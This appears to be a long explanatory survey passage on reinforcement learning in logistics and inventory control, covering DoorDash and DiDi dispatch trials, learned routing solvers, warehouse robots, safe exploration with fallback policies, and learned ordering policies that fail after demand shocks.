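*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a DoorDash system that changes one setting in a conventional optimiser, which still assigns couriers to orders. The setting determines how much fast delivery counts compared with efficient use of couriers. For each store, about every 20 seconds, the policy multiplies the usual weight on speed by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2.

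Suppose two orders are ready at one restaurant. With two couriers, each courier works for 20 minutes and each customer waits 25. If one courier takes both orders, the courier works for 28 minutes and the customers wait 25 and 33. The optimiser minimises courier minutes plus λ times customer minutes. Separate deliveries total 40 + 50λ and the combined trip totals 28 + 58λ, so the combined trip has the lower total when λ is below 1.5. If λ is usually 1.6, the optimiser sends two couriers. A multiplier of 0.9 lowers λ to 1.44, so the optimiser sends one.

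The policy is a tiny neural network with about 420 parameters and three inputs: outstanding deliveries, the local supply of couriers, and how long couriers wait at the store. It learned from about 3.5 million records, which DoorDash collected by trying random multipliers in 0.5 percent of its regions at a time. During training, a penalty lowered the estimated value of multipliers that the records did not support well.

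DoorDash then tested the policy for two weeks in about 4,000 regions, assigning each region to the old or new system every two hours. The share of deliveries that couriers combined with others rose by 0.5 percentage points. Courier time per delivery fell by 1.3 seconds from an average of more than 19 minutes. This saves about 0.1 percent of courier time, or roughly 350 hours per million deliveries. Delivery times and the share of orders more than 20 minutes late did not change detectably.

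Regions are not fully independent, because a courier can work on both sides of a border. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists complex interactions between regions among the conditions that can make switchbacks unsuitable. Even a little interference could matter when the effect is this small.

Competition between delivery companies also complicates dispatching, and researchers have so far studied it in simulation. *Partially Observable Learning for Multi-Platform Dispatch Optimization* (2026) divides eight days of orders from the Chinese company Meituan among several simulated platforms, whose couriers may reject orders.

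### Effects on drivers and couriers

A dispatch policy can complete more trips and still reduce drivers' income. Zhang and colleagues tested two incomplete versions of DiDi's newest system on live traffic. One version, which left out the extra training on difficult comparisons, raised the completion rate by 0.10 percent and lowered driver income by 0.26 percent. The other, which kept ambiguous training data that the full system discards, raised completions by 0.17 percent and lowered income by 0.37 percent. The paper gives no significance tests for these versions, so chance may account for some of the drops in income. But the reward model learned only from whether trips were completed, so its training did not directly protect drivers' income.

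The final version raised average income, but some drivers could still have earned less. For example, if drivers start with equal earnings, a gain of 1.5 percent for nine-tenths of them and a loss of 7 percent for the rest gives an average gain of 0.65 percent, about what DiDi reported. The policy delays more offers with long pickups or a low past acceptance rate, so drivers in remote areas, or those who often decline trips, may receive fewer offers. Zhang and colleagues report results by city and time of day, but not the spread of income between drivers.

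In the 2022 test, driver income rose by a reported average of 1.34 percent, but it rose by 1.98 percent in one large city and fell by 0.74 percent in a small one. The average weights cities by their number of requests, and two large cities supplied 86 percent of those. If every city counted equally, the average would be about 0.58 percent. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that planning ahead helps less where drivers and requests are sparse.

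How combining deliveries affects couriers depends on how the company pays them. In the restaurant example, combining the orders reduces total courier time from 40 minutes to 28. Couriers paid a fixed amount per delivery can then earn more per hour, but couriers paid for active time lose 12 paid minutes between them. Wu and colleagues recommend monitoring couriers' waiting time and workload, but their published results do not include pay.

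Pressure to deliver quickly is harder to assess. DoorDash's reward penalises both the customer's wait and any courier time beyond the direct trip, so a slow restaurant or a traffic jam lowers the score just as a slow courier does. Although the policy sets no individual deadlines, a company that judged couriers by these measures could encourage them to hurry. The DoorDash trial provides no data on accidents, speeding or other safety outcomes, so it is unclear whether this happens.

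A dispatching policy can also cause a shortage of drivers. Suppose 100 drivers each spend 5 minutes reaching a passenger and 15 minutes on the trip, so that together they complete 300 trips an hour. If demand rises and the policy sends drivers to passengers 15 minutes away, each job takes 30 minutes and they complete only 200. Even fewer drivers are then free nearby, so pickups take even longer. Economists call this a wild goose chase. Azagirre and colleagues note that a platform can avoid it by waiting for a closer match or by turning down some requests, although both options make some passengers worse off.

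### Learned solvers for vehicle routing

Planning a day's parcel rounds is a different problem because the planner knows all the stops in advance. In the capacitated vehicle routing problem, the goal is to find the shortest set of routes that visits every customer once without exceeding any vehicle's capacity. No known method solves large cases exactly in reasonable time, so planners rely on heuristics, which find good routes without proving they are the shortest.

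Two of the strongest classical solvers for vehicle routing are hybrid genetic search (HGS) and the Lin–Kernighan–Helsgaun solver (LKH). *Rethinking Positional Encoding for Neural Vehicle Routing* (2026) describes how HGS keeps a collection of solutions, combines them, and improves the results through local changes. LKH repeatedly replaces links between stops in a single solution. Most learned solvers use a neural network to choose the next stop or to rebuild part of an existing route. Some are trained by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for shorter routes, and others learn to copy solutions from a classical solver.

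*Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared them on public benchmark problems with varied layouts. The next table gives the average excess over the shortest known solution, followed by the average running time.

| Problem and solver | Under 1,000 stops | 1,000 to 10,000 stops |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle, LKH-3 | 0.00%, 8 s | 0.01%, 11 min |
| One vehicle, DRHG (learned) | 0.10%, 13 min | 1.46%, 48 min |
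| One vehicle, L2R (reinforcement learning) | 5.89%, 2 s | 9.22%, 16 s |
| One vehicle, nearest stop next | 25.29%, 0.01 s | 26.66%, 0.3 s |
| Fleet, HGS | 0.29%, 2 min | 3.59%, 24 min |
| Fleet, AILS-II (classical) | 0.57%, 2 min | 1.58%, 23 min |
| Fleet, BQ (learned) | 8.87%, 4 s | 20.28%, 40 s |
| Fleet, nearest stop next | 21.17%, 0.03 s | 15.18%, 1 s |

DRHG came closest to LKH-3 but took about a hundred times as long on the smaller problems. L2R and BQ were fast and might be useful when a planner needs a rough answer within seconds. The table doesn't establish this advantage, because it gives the time the classical solvers took to reach their best solution, and they may have found better solutions than the learned solvers much earlier. On the larger fleet problems, BQ did worse than driving to the nearest remaining stop, but that group had only five problems.

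Some classical methods also perform poorly on large problems. On problems with 10,000 to 100,000 stops, HGS produced solutions 7.86 percent worse than the best known, compared with 1.58 percent for AILS-II. A learned solver that beats HGS at this size may therefore not beat the best classical method.

Earlier tests made learned solvers look better because they used uniformly scattered stops, like the training data. GenSCO came within 0.03 percent of LKH-3 on such problems with 1,000 stops, but it was 35 percent above the best known solutions on the varied problems with 1,000 to 10,000 stops. In the second test, most learned solvers also ran without extra local search, a stricter condition than they would face in a company's actual use.

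The newest approach uses AI to decide where classical solvers should search. In *Revisiting Learning to Delegate*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) start with a complete set of routes, select a few, and let a classical solver, LKH or HGS, improve them before selecting again. They had the language model GPT-6 Astra write programs to select the routes, in a search that cost about 110 dollars. On unfamiliar problems with 2,000 customers, the chosen program reduced route length by 2.71 percent using LKH, compared with 2.22 and 2.09 percent for two neural networks trained to make the same choice. But a simple rule that groups neighbouring routes did almost as well, at 2.70 percent. Two other generated programs did slightly better than this rule on most tests, but Wang and colleagues picked them after seeing the test results.

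### Empty containers

Containers pile up wherever imports exceed exports. If a port receives 100 full containers a week and sends out 60, it gains 40 empty ones, while exporters elsewhere may run short. A shipping line has to send the empties back before it knows how many each port will need.

Repositioning empty containers resembles ordering stock with a long lead time, except that each container sent to one port is taken from another. A policy that handles each port separately may fix one shortage by causing another. *A Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Resource Balancing* (2019) therefore treats the network as several cooperating agents and measures the share of container demand they meet. *Optimizing Empty Container Repositioning and Fleet Deployment via Configurable Semi-POMDPs* (2022) also covers the assignment of ships to routes, which determines how many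 empty containers each route can carry. Neither study was a live trial at a shipping line.

### Warehouse robots

Robots can delay each other in ways that cannot be seen from any single robot's route. *DeepFleet* (2025), which introduces models that predict how warehouse robots move, describes how fleets of hundreds of robots produce congestion, deadlocks and waves of stopped traffic.

A learned policy can prevent some of this by choosing which robots plan their paths first, since later robots have to avoid the paths already planned. In the simulations of *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026), congestion built up steadily under the ordinary planner. When the learned policy took over a warehouse that was already congested, traffic began to clear and the robots completed more tasks.

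*Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues, 2026) studies warehouses whose shelves are packed so tightly that robots must move some to reach others. Moving the obstructing shelves to another block fills the travel lanes, while shuffling them within the block takes longer. In simulation, a policy that adjusted this choice during operation increased throughput by an average of 5.0 percent across layouts and fleet sizes, and by 8.4 percent when conditions changed.

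Packing and labelling lines can cause jams too. If a line sends out 120 packages a minute and the conveyors beyond it handle 100, a buffer with room for 200 fills in ten minutes, and the conveyors stop. A reward that counts only labelled packages would encourage this. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) therefore includes downstream congestion in its objective and trains on existing data so that training doesn't cause jams.

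Such policies can also change the work people do. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) models the decision of whether to send storage bins to human or robotic stations. It assumes that robots are less likely to empty a bin the more items it holds. A policy that maximises emptied bins might therefore send the fullest ones to people, who would handle more items per bin even if the number of bins at their station stayed the same.

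## Exploration on live stock

A reinforcement learning policy improves by trying actions whose results it can't yet predict. A bad order in a simulator wastes only computing time, but in a real warehouse the goods arrive after the lead time, tie up money and shelf space, and usually can't be returned.

The earlier product has demand of about 100 per period, a lead time of four periods and a base-stock target of 557. At 1 per leftover unit and 9 per missing unit, it normally costs about 78 per period. Doubling a single order of 100 adds about 80, because the extra units sit in the warehouse for a period before the base-stock rule corrects the excess. Skipping the order adds about 350. The damage lasts much longer for slow sellers. At two units a week, 100 unwanted units take almost a year to sell.

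A company that placed random orders for 1 percent of a million product-warehouse pairs would make 10,000 deliberate errors in each review cycle. If half of these doubled an order and half skipped one, and every product resembled this one, total cost would rise by about 2.7 percent. The learned policy of Temizöz and colleagues cost slightly under 1 percent less than the best simple rule in their larger lost-sales tests. The company would also have placed 50,000 such orders before it saw the results of the first 10,000.

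Live operations are also too slow to supply the usual amount of training data. *Contextual Bandits for Evaluating and Improving Inventory Control Policies* (2023) describes training a policy in a simulator on billions of "years" of data. A retailer with a million product-warehouse pairs collects a million product-years each year, so it would need a thousand years to collect a billion.

### When the best current estimate is enough

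Exploration is often unnecessary in inventory control. When demand is exogenous, replaying recorded demand can score any ordering policy, so random orders would reveal nothing more about demand. Andaz and colleagues point to a proof that problems with this structure need only about as much data as supervised learning, whereas reinforcement learning in general can need data that grows exponentially with the number of periods.

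Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that a company can learn in this setting without any deliberate exploration. Their basic method resembles the predict-then-optimise approach:

1. Count how often each level of demand has followed each other level, and use these counts to estimate the probabilities.
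2. Use dynamic programming to find the policy that would be best if the estimates were correct.
3. Follow that policy for one episode, such as a season, add the observed demand to the counts, and repeat.

Their theorem bounds the regret, the total reward lost compared with always using the best policy. With high probability, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound on the average loss per episode roughly halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The regret bound also grows with the square of the episode's length and in proportion to the number of possible demand states, but it does not depend on the number of stock levels or order sizes.

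A one-period version of the problem shows why the number of possible orders matters so little. Each observed demand reveals how every order size would have performed, so adding more sizes only raises the chance that one looks good by luck. Going from 100 possible sizes to 1,000 raises the bound on the loss by only about 22 percent.

The theorem assumes that the company observes the exogenous inputs in full and knows exactly how orders change stock and reward. Demand must also have a finite number of states and follow the same probabilities in every episode. If a policy uses many features, as Alibaba's does with 190 per product and day, the number of possible states is enormous and the bound gives little assurance. Liang and colleagues extend the result to continuous stock levels, but any error in how their formula represents future rewards can then cause a loss in every episode. Their tests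 were small and used synthetic data. In one, with five system states, five exogenous states and three actions, the method without exploration lost less than a version designed to favour uncertain options.

Other results suggest that the structure of inventory problems matters more than exploration. *VC Theory for Inventory Policies* (2024) studies how well a rule chosen from past data performs on new data. For base-stock policies, the bound on the error doesn't grow with the number of periods, and for (s,S) policies it grows only logarithmically. *Don't Follow RL Blindly*, a paper by Fan and colleagues on ordering with fixed costs, argues that a method designed for inventory can learn from fewer samples than general reinforcement learning requires.

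Qin, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2026) prove in *Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* that choosing which period's demand to observe next improves a learner's worst-case performance by at most a constant factor. Their proof covers fully observed demand with backlog and immediate delivery.

### What a company can learn only by ordering

Exploration is useful when the result of an order depends on something that past records don't show. Suppose a supplier gives a discount on orders of 500 units or more, but the policy has never ordered more than 300 and calculates costs at a fixed price. It will miss the same saving every period, so its regret grows in proportion to time. Liang and colleagues prove that any method without exploration can fail in this way when the reward or the effect of an action is unknown.

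Censored demand is the most common case, but a shop doesn't necessarily need random orders to deal with it. Huh and Rusmevichientong (2009) proposed a rule that, as *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (2017) explains, adjusts stock in the direction that lowers cost. With a shortage cost of 9 and a leftover cost of 1, the simplest version raises the shop's target by nine small steps after a stockout and lowers it by one step after any other period, so the shop never has to know how many customers it turned away. The target stops drifting when stockouts occur in one period out of ten, which is the newsvendor solution.

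This rule's regret grows with the square root of time, which is the best possible rate. When demand comes in whole units, the shop also needs to know whether it turned anyone away. If it stocks 100 units and sells 100, demand may have been exactly 100 or much higher.

A more deliberate approach is to start with too much stock and reduce it. *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the demand distribution from sales, then shifts the estimate towards higher demand, by more when there is less data. Dynamic programming turns this estimate into stock targets. As sales data accumulate, the shift shrinks and the targets fall towards the best level, but with high probability they never fall below it. Under assumptions that include immediate delivery and independent demand, regret grows at the same rate as it would if the company could see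 all demand.

The grocer whose strawberry orders drifted from 100 towards 80 could have avoided this by starting with orders of 150. The grocer would then have recorded the true demand, which was 80 on half the days and 120 on the others.

Stocking too much is also cheaper than stocking too little when shortages cost more than leftovers. In the one-period newsvendor example, stocking 150 costs about 15 more per period than the best level of 126, while stocking 100 costs about 45 more and gives less information about demand. For a fashion item with a thin margin and little resale value, stocking too much can be the more expensive error.

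When a company can't experiment and must train only on old records, Han and colleagues recommend the opposite adjustment for the same uncertainty. They lower the demand estimate, which keeps stock targets within the range that past data cover.

Qin and colleagues show that if only a tenth of the old records reach the stock level needed to learn the best policy, a company may need ten times as many records in total. They also show that a company can know the best policy without knowing what it costs. For example, a shop that wants to meet all demand in 90 percent of periods might stock 130 units and find that demand is at most 126 in 90 percent of them. It then knows that 126 is the right level, but it still can't tell whether it loses five sales or 200 on the busiest days. These results assume that past stock levels did not respond to the demand in the same records, an assumption that ordinary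 ordering systems often violate.

### Testing several stock targets at once

Lead times make it harder to compare targets, because each one needs a long trial. Zhang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies*, shorten the process by using sales under a high target to calculate what would have happened under every lower one. The idea is easiest to see without a lead time. If a shop with 140 units sells 120, it knows that it would have sold 110 with a stock of 110. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same calculation works for base-stock policies with a lead time. Their method has four steps:

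1. List the targets that could still be the best.
2. Use only the highest of them for a while.
3. Calculate the cost of all the others from the same sales, and remove those that are clearly worse.
4. Return to the starting state and repeat with a trial four times as long.

The regret again grows with the square root of time. If testing a target showed only that target's performance, a standard method's regret would grow with time to the power of two-thirds. Over 1,000 periods, these functions reach about 32 and 100, ignoring constants, which may differ. In simulations, the method matched or beat methods designed for the specific problems. But the model starts with an empty warehouse and no outstanding orders, and few retailers would empty a warehouse to begin a new trial.

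Demand can also change after the company has ruled out a high target. For immediate delivery, *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (Amiri, Sinclair and Udenio, 2026) gives an algorithm that occasionally returns to the highest stock level to check for this. When deliveries take time and unmet demand is lost, such checks would keep interrupting the long runs needed to estimate costs, because the calculation works only while targets stay level or rise. The algorithm for that case instead looks for changes in the shape of the cost curve, but its guarantee is weaker. If customers wait when stock runs out, the company sees all demand and needs no special checks.

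### Suppliers, prices and new products

A company may also have to test how a supplier responds to orders larger than any it has placed before. *Learning to Order for Inventory Systems with Lost Sales and Uncertain Supplies* (2022) studies policies that order the same amount every period from an unreliable supplier. Cost may rise and fall several times as the order size increases, so a search that changes the order in small steps could settle on a poor quantity. The method instead tries a range of quantities and gradually drops those that perform badly. It considers only quantities that bring in less stock, on average, than customers demand, because stock would otherwise grow without limit.

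Asking the supplier is often cheaper than experimenting, especially to learn about published discounts or minimum orders. Asking is less useful for learning how the supplier will divide scarce goods among customers, since the supplier may not know or may not want to say.

Selling prices raise a similar problem. Records of sales at 10 dollars don't show how many people would buy at 8 dollars, so a company can't use past demand to evaluate every action of a policy that sets both prices and orders. A new product has no sales history. The company can estimate demand from similar products, but its first order is still partly an experiment.

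### Spending a budget on exploration

Safe exploration algorithms let a policy try unfamiliar actions while limiting the expected harm. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm whose expected total reward must, at every point, be at least a chosen fraction of what a known baseline policy would have earned. Before using a new policy, the algorithm calculates a pessimistic estimate of that policy's reward. If the total might fall below the limit, it uses the baseline instead.

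Suppose the baseline earns 100 per period and the required fraction is 95 percent. After 19 periods with the baseline, the company has earned 1,900. It can then try the new policy for one period, even if that policy earns nothing, because 1,900 is exactly 95 percent of the 2,000 that the baseline would have earned in 20 periods.

Garcelon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated warehouse with room for six units. The baseline, a threshold rule, earned 0.565 per period and the best policy earned 0.603, so the algorithm could improve on the baseline by at most about 7 percent. Their algorithm never broke the limit, while the same learner without the limit often did during the first 15,000 steps. The manager in this problem orders once a month, so those 15,000 steps represent 1,250 years, and the full test of 70,000 steps represents more than 5,800.

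A budget can also protect against a learner that never finds a good policy. *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (2021) tested a learner on a similar inventory problem, using a linear formula that couldn't represent the best threshold rule. The learner did worse than the baseline without a budget but stayed close to it when a budget was imposed.

A cumulative budget still allows one very bad season after several good ones. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) therefore requires the expected reward to be acceptable in each episode. This constraint does not control how harm is spread within an episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose measuring the longest unbroken run of violations as well as the total. A medicine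 that is unavailable for 20 days in a row has the same total as one that is unavailable on 20 separate days, but the long gap may be much more dangerous. Long gaps are a particular risk in inventory because a corrective order takes a full lead time to arrive.

### Falling back on a known policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, describe a method called SOOPER that checks each action before taking it. It needs a cautious fallback policy, a model of the system and, as in a constrained MDP, a budget for total cost. The method works as follows:

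1. Add up the cost so far in the current episode.
2. Estimate the future cost of taking the proposed action now and following the fallback policy afterwards. Add a penalty where the model is uncertain.
3. If the two amounts together are below the budget, take the proposed action. Otherwise, use the fallback policy.
4. After the episode, update the model with the new data and train the exploring policy in simulation.

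In the simulation, a run ends whenever the fallback would take over, and the exploring policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned from there. The policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely earn more. It also gets a bonus for visiting states the model is uncertain about, which helps improve the model and allows more actions to pass the check later.

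For an inventory system, the fallback could be the base-stock rule with a target of 557. Suppose the company allows 60 missing units in a 13-week quarter and has used 15 by week 5. The inventory position is 450, so the fallback would order 107, but the learned policy proposes 40. With an order of 40, the company expects to be about 23 units short in week 9, when the order arrives, and about two short in each of the other eight remaining weeks. The projected total is 15 + 23 + 16 = 54. If the penalty for uncertainty is 10, the total becomes 64, which exceeds the limit of 60, so the company orders 107 instead.

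Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They assume that the system changes smoothly, that the model's error estimates are reliable, and that the fallback is safe from the start. The fallback must also be at least as safe as the best policy from every state the system may reach. In their hardware test, a remote-controlled race car learned to reach a goal behind obstacles. It earned roughly twice the reward of its initial policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout training.

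The car made 60 decisions per second, so it made more decisions in one second than a system that orders weekly makes in a year. The researchers could also return it to a starting position after each run. They say that learning without such resets remains an open problem, and a working warehouse has no natural reset.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, reduce the size of an exploratory step instead of switching to another policy. Suppose the usual order is 100 units and the exploring policy would order 140. If each extra unit adds 0.05 to the cost and only 1 remains in the cost budget, the order can rise to 120. The calculation depends on accurate cost estimates, and the researchers warn that it doesn't control costs reliably early in training, when the estimates are poor.

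### Orders already on the way

A fallback policy can change the next order but can't remove the goods already in transit. Suppose a warehouse has 60 units on the shelf, room for 300, and steady demand of 100 a week. For four weeks, the exploring policy orders 200 units a week. The fallback, a base-stock rule, then takes over and stops ordering, but the earlier orders still arrive. Stock rises to 160, 260, 360 and then 460, so the warehouse overflows in the third week of deliveries.

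To prevent this, the fallback had to take over after the second large order. By then, the shelf still held 60 units and none of the extra goods had arrived, so a check based only on current stock would have missed the problem. A check that includes outstanding orders could catch it, but only by forecasting demand over the lead time. If the forecast is uncertain, the penalty will either stop most exploration or, if too small, let unsafe orders through.

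Ordering too little is just as hard to reverse. If the exploring policy orders nothing for four weeks, the fallback can place a large order as soon as it takes over, but nothing will arrive for another four weeks. The 60 units on the shelf will cover less than one week of demand. The guarantee also assumes that the fallback is safe from the start, which is false if the company switches the system on when too many or too few goods are already on the way.

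Lim and Bloem derive a related condition for limits on stock. In their model, a warehouse that is within its limits today may still exceed them later, because goods in transit may arrive faster than it can clear them. Their sufficient condition is that the largest arrival rate from a full pipeline stays below the largest shipping rate from a full warehouse. If goods spend an average of four weeks in transit and a full warehouse can ship 150 units a week, the company should keep fewer than 600 units in transit. This assumes customers want all 150. With demand of only 100 a week, a limit of 400 would be safer.

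None of the papers that propose these safe exploration algorithms tests them on a real supply chain. The inventory tests were small simulations, and the hardware test used a car. DoorDash explored on live deliveries by trying random dispatch settings, but it could change a setting within seconds. An ordering experiment may affect stock for weeks.

The fallback may also leave little to gain from exploring. In SafeOR-Gym's inventory problem, Ramanujam and colleagues found that a rule that orders a fixed quantity when stock runs low came within about 2.8 percent of the best possible reward. It earned roughly 40 to 50 percent more than the best of the safe learning algorithms. An (s,S) rule did about as well as those algorithms, so a company should tune its fallback carefully before paying for experiments to improve on it.

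## Conditions the policy was not trained on

A learned policy can order sensibly for months and then place absurd orders after a sudden change, because training teaches it little about situations that rarely occur. Maggiar and colleagues at Amazon demonstrated this in an artificial lost-sales problem with stable demand. They used DirectBackprop to train one policy for 40,000 simulated products, giving it each product's price, costs, stock, and last 32 periods of demand.

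With a lead time of seven periods, the policy earned on average 5.7 percent more than a base-stock rule, even though that rule used the true demand distribution. The researchers then plotted the policy's orders for a product with a lead time of two periods, varying the stock on the shelf and the stock due next period. The best order never rises when stock rises, but the learned policy's order did in parts of the plot.

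The states that the policy visited during the test clustered in one small region. Training concentrates on such a region because it adjusts the policy only for states that occur in the simulated runs. If a product usually has 50 to 250 units on the shelf, a foolish order when there are 600 has almost no effect on the average reward in training, or in the test as long as demand stays stable. This is why the average reward didn't reveal the fault. With a lead time of five periods, irregular orders were more common in states with stock on the shelf but little on the way, a combination that rarely occurs in normal operation.

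The same irregularity appeared for some perishable products with a shelf life of three periods, and again it did not show in the averages. At a shelf life of two periods, the learned policy earned 23 percent more than a base-stock rule whose targets ignored expiry. This lead was mostly due to the rule's weakness, since the policy earned 0.5 to 0.7 percent less than the best base-stock target for each product at every shelf life tested. That second comparison is slightly unfair to the policy, because the researchers found the best targets by searching on the test products, which no firm could do in advance.

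### One demand shock and a long lead time

A short surge in demand can leave a warehouse in unfamiliar states weeks after the surge has ended. In the running example, demand is 100 a week, the lead time is four weeks and the target is 557. Suppose demand doubles for three weeks, and unmet demand is lost but the planner can see how much there was. Each week, the planner sets the target to five times the previous week's demand plus the usual safety margin of 57.

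| Week | Demand | Stock after delivery | Order | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 157 | 100 | 43 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 657 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 657 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 100 | 657 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 100 | 657 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 100 | 557 | 0 | 0 |

The large order from week 2 arrives in week 6, when demand has been normal for two weeks. Stock rises to more than four times its usual level and doesn't return to 157 until week 13. A planner who had kept the target at 557 would have lost the same 243 sales and been back to normal in week 6. But nobody can tell in week 2 how long the surge will last. If it had lasted ten weeks, the large order would have let the warehouse meet all demand from week 6 onwards, while with the fixed target it would have kept losing sales.

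The base-stock rule recovers from its mistake because it orders nothing while the inventory position is above the target. A learned policy may not recover. In week 8 there are 657 units on the shelf and nothing on the way, a state that may never have occurred in training. If the policy keeps ordering 150 units a week, stock will grow by 50 units a week once those orders arrive, taking the inventory further from the states in the training data.

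### The earthquake test and structural penalties

Maggiar and colleagues found a feedback loop when they tested policies on sales records from Corporación Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery retailer. They trained the policies on 42 weeks of 2013 that did not include Christmas, and tested them on 30,000 product histories starting in January 2014. Orders took five weeks to arrive. Demand jumped after the earthquake of April 2016, and one policy then ordered more and more as its stock grew. For one product, its orders were sensible up to about 300 units in stock and essentially noise above that.

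Their remedy, the structure-informed policy network, adds known properties of good orders to the training objective. Operations researchers have proved that, with lost sales and a fixed lead time, an extra unit of stock should never raise the order and should lower it by at most one unit. A unit due to arrive late should lower it at least as much as a unit already on the shelf, because customers will probably buy the unit on the shelf before the new order arrives. Training then maximises

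reward − λ × sum of (size of each violation)²,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If one more unit on the shelf raises the order by 0.3 units, the violation is 0.3 and its square 0.09. With λ = 100,000, the penalty is 9,000, about twice what an average product earned per period in the artificial problem. The calculation is cheap because the training program already computes how the order responds to each input.

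In the artificial problem, the penalty changed average reward by between +0.07 and −0.26 percent, and the contour plots became much more regular. The penalty helped on the earthquake data. For each training set size, the researchers trained 200 policies with the penalty and 200 without it. The table gives their average reward per product per week.

| Products in training | Mean, no penalty | Median, no penalty | Median, with penalty |
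|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.37 billion | 2,119 | 2,134 |
| 1,000 | −735,000 | 2,198 | 2,200 |
| 10,000 | 2,232 | 2,240 | 2,240 |

The typical policy did almost as well without the penalty, but a few failed so badly that they pulled the mean far below zero. A company that trained one policy and checked only its reward in normal weeks could have deployed one of the failures. The paper reports normal means for the penalised policies, but they are identical to the unpenalised medians, probably because of a copying error. Its chart for 1,000 products does show fewer very poor results with the penalty.

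More training data also removed most of the problem. Amazon and Alibaba train on tens or hundreds of thousands of histories, so they are probably less exposed than a retailer with 1,000 products. In a separate test with about 33,000 histories and no lead time, a learned policy earned 0.62 percent more than a predict-then-optimise system before the earthquake, and 0.85 percent more over the whole period including it. Without a lead time, however, there are no outstanding orders to push stock far outside the range seen in training.

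The penalty applies only to states that occur in training, so good behaviour elsewhere depends on the network generalising. The properties it enforces can also be wrong for a particular business. Under an (s,S) policy, the best order can jump from zero to a full lot when stock falls by one unit, which breaks the rule that one unit of stock should change the order by at most one. A firm with fixed ordering costs would therefore penalise correct decisions. DeepStock's built-in stock target pushes orders in a similar direction, although its network can learn to undo this. With any training method, a firm can draw the contour plots before deployment by feeding the policy invented stock levels and checking the orders.

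### Changes in lead time, supply and cost

A longer lead time causes shortages even if demand stays the same. Suppose deliveries in the running example take six weeks instead of four. The target of 557 now has to cover seven weeks of demand, so it can supply only 557/7, or about 80, units a week, and a fifth of demand goes unmet. The right target is 700 + 1.28 × 52.9, or about 768. Alibaba's policy takes the lead time as an input, so it can adjust once someone updates it, but it does so reliably only within the range of lead times used in training.

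When a shock limits how much a supplier can ship, ordering more does not increase deliveries, so the firm has to find another source or decide which customers to serve.

A change in costs is the easiest kind for a formula to handle. If the holding cost rises from 1 to 3, the newsvendor ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.75 and the target from 557 to 530, and a planner can update the target the same day. A network can also adjust if costs are among its inputs, as they are in Maggiar and colleagues' policy, but one trained with a single set of costs must be retrained.

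### Retraining and training on varied conditions

Alibaba aims to retrain its policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, according to Xie and colleagues. If demand changes the day after a retraining, the existing policy stays in use for about 45 days. Half of the next policy's training data comes from before the change, and only the policy after that is trained entirely on the new conditions. A shock that lasts a month is over before any policy trained on it is deployed, and that policy then applies what it learned from the shock to normal weeks.

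Between retrainings, the policy can respond only through its inputs, such as recent demand and upcoming promotions. With a 90-day window, the training data for a policy trained in October includes no data from the previous November's Singles' Day. A longer window would include that day but also give more weight to outdated conditions.

Another approach is to include many conditions in the training from the start. The learned policies in the regime-switching study coped with fivefold swings in demand because their training included both regimes. Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Generalization in Inventory Management*, extend this idea to lead times and costs:

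1. Experts choose a wide range for each parameter, such as average demand, lead time and the cost of a lost sale.
2. The program draws many combinations from these ranges and trains one policy on all of them, with the parameters as inputs.
3. In use, a statistical method keeps estimating the current demand and lead-time distributions from sales and delivery records.
4. The policy orders according to the latest estimates, without retraining.

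In simulation, this policy beat base-stock and capped base-stock rules when all methods had the true parameters. When the parameters were unknown, it beat several algorithms designed to learn them during operation. But the test problems came from the same ranges as the training problems, so the simulations didn't test shocks beyond what the experts thought possible.

The estimates can also lag behind changes in demand. If the record holds 50 weeks of demand at 100 and three at 200, an estimator that weights all weeks equally puts average demand at about 106. An estimator that uses only the last five weeks gives 160, but it also reacts more to random variation. The planner faced the same choice in week 2 of the demand surge, and a more versatile policy doesn't remove it.

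### Planning for the worst case

Distributionally robust control defines a set of plausible demand distributions, instead of relying on a single estimate, and picks the policy whose expected cost is lowest under the worst of them. *Distributionally Robust Dynamic Inventory Control* (Leng, Long and colleagues, 2026) derives such a policy for stations where drivers swap empty car batteries for full ones. Its set contains every distribution of demand between zero and the station's capacity whose mean equals the latest observed demand.

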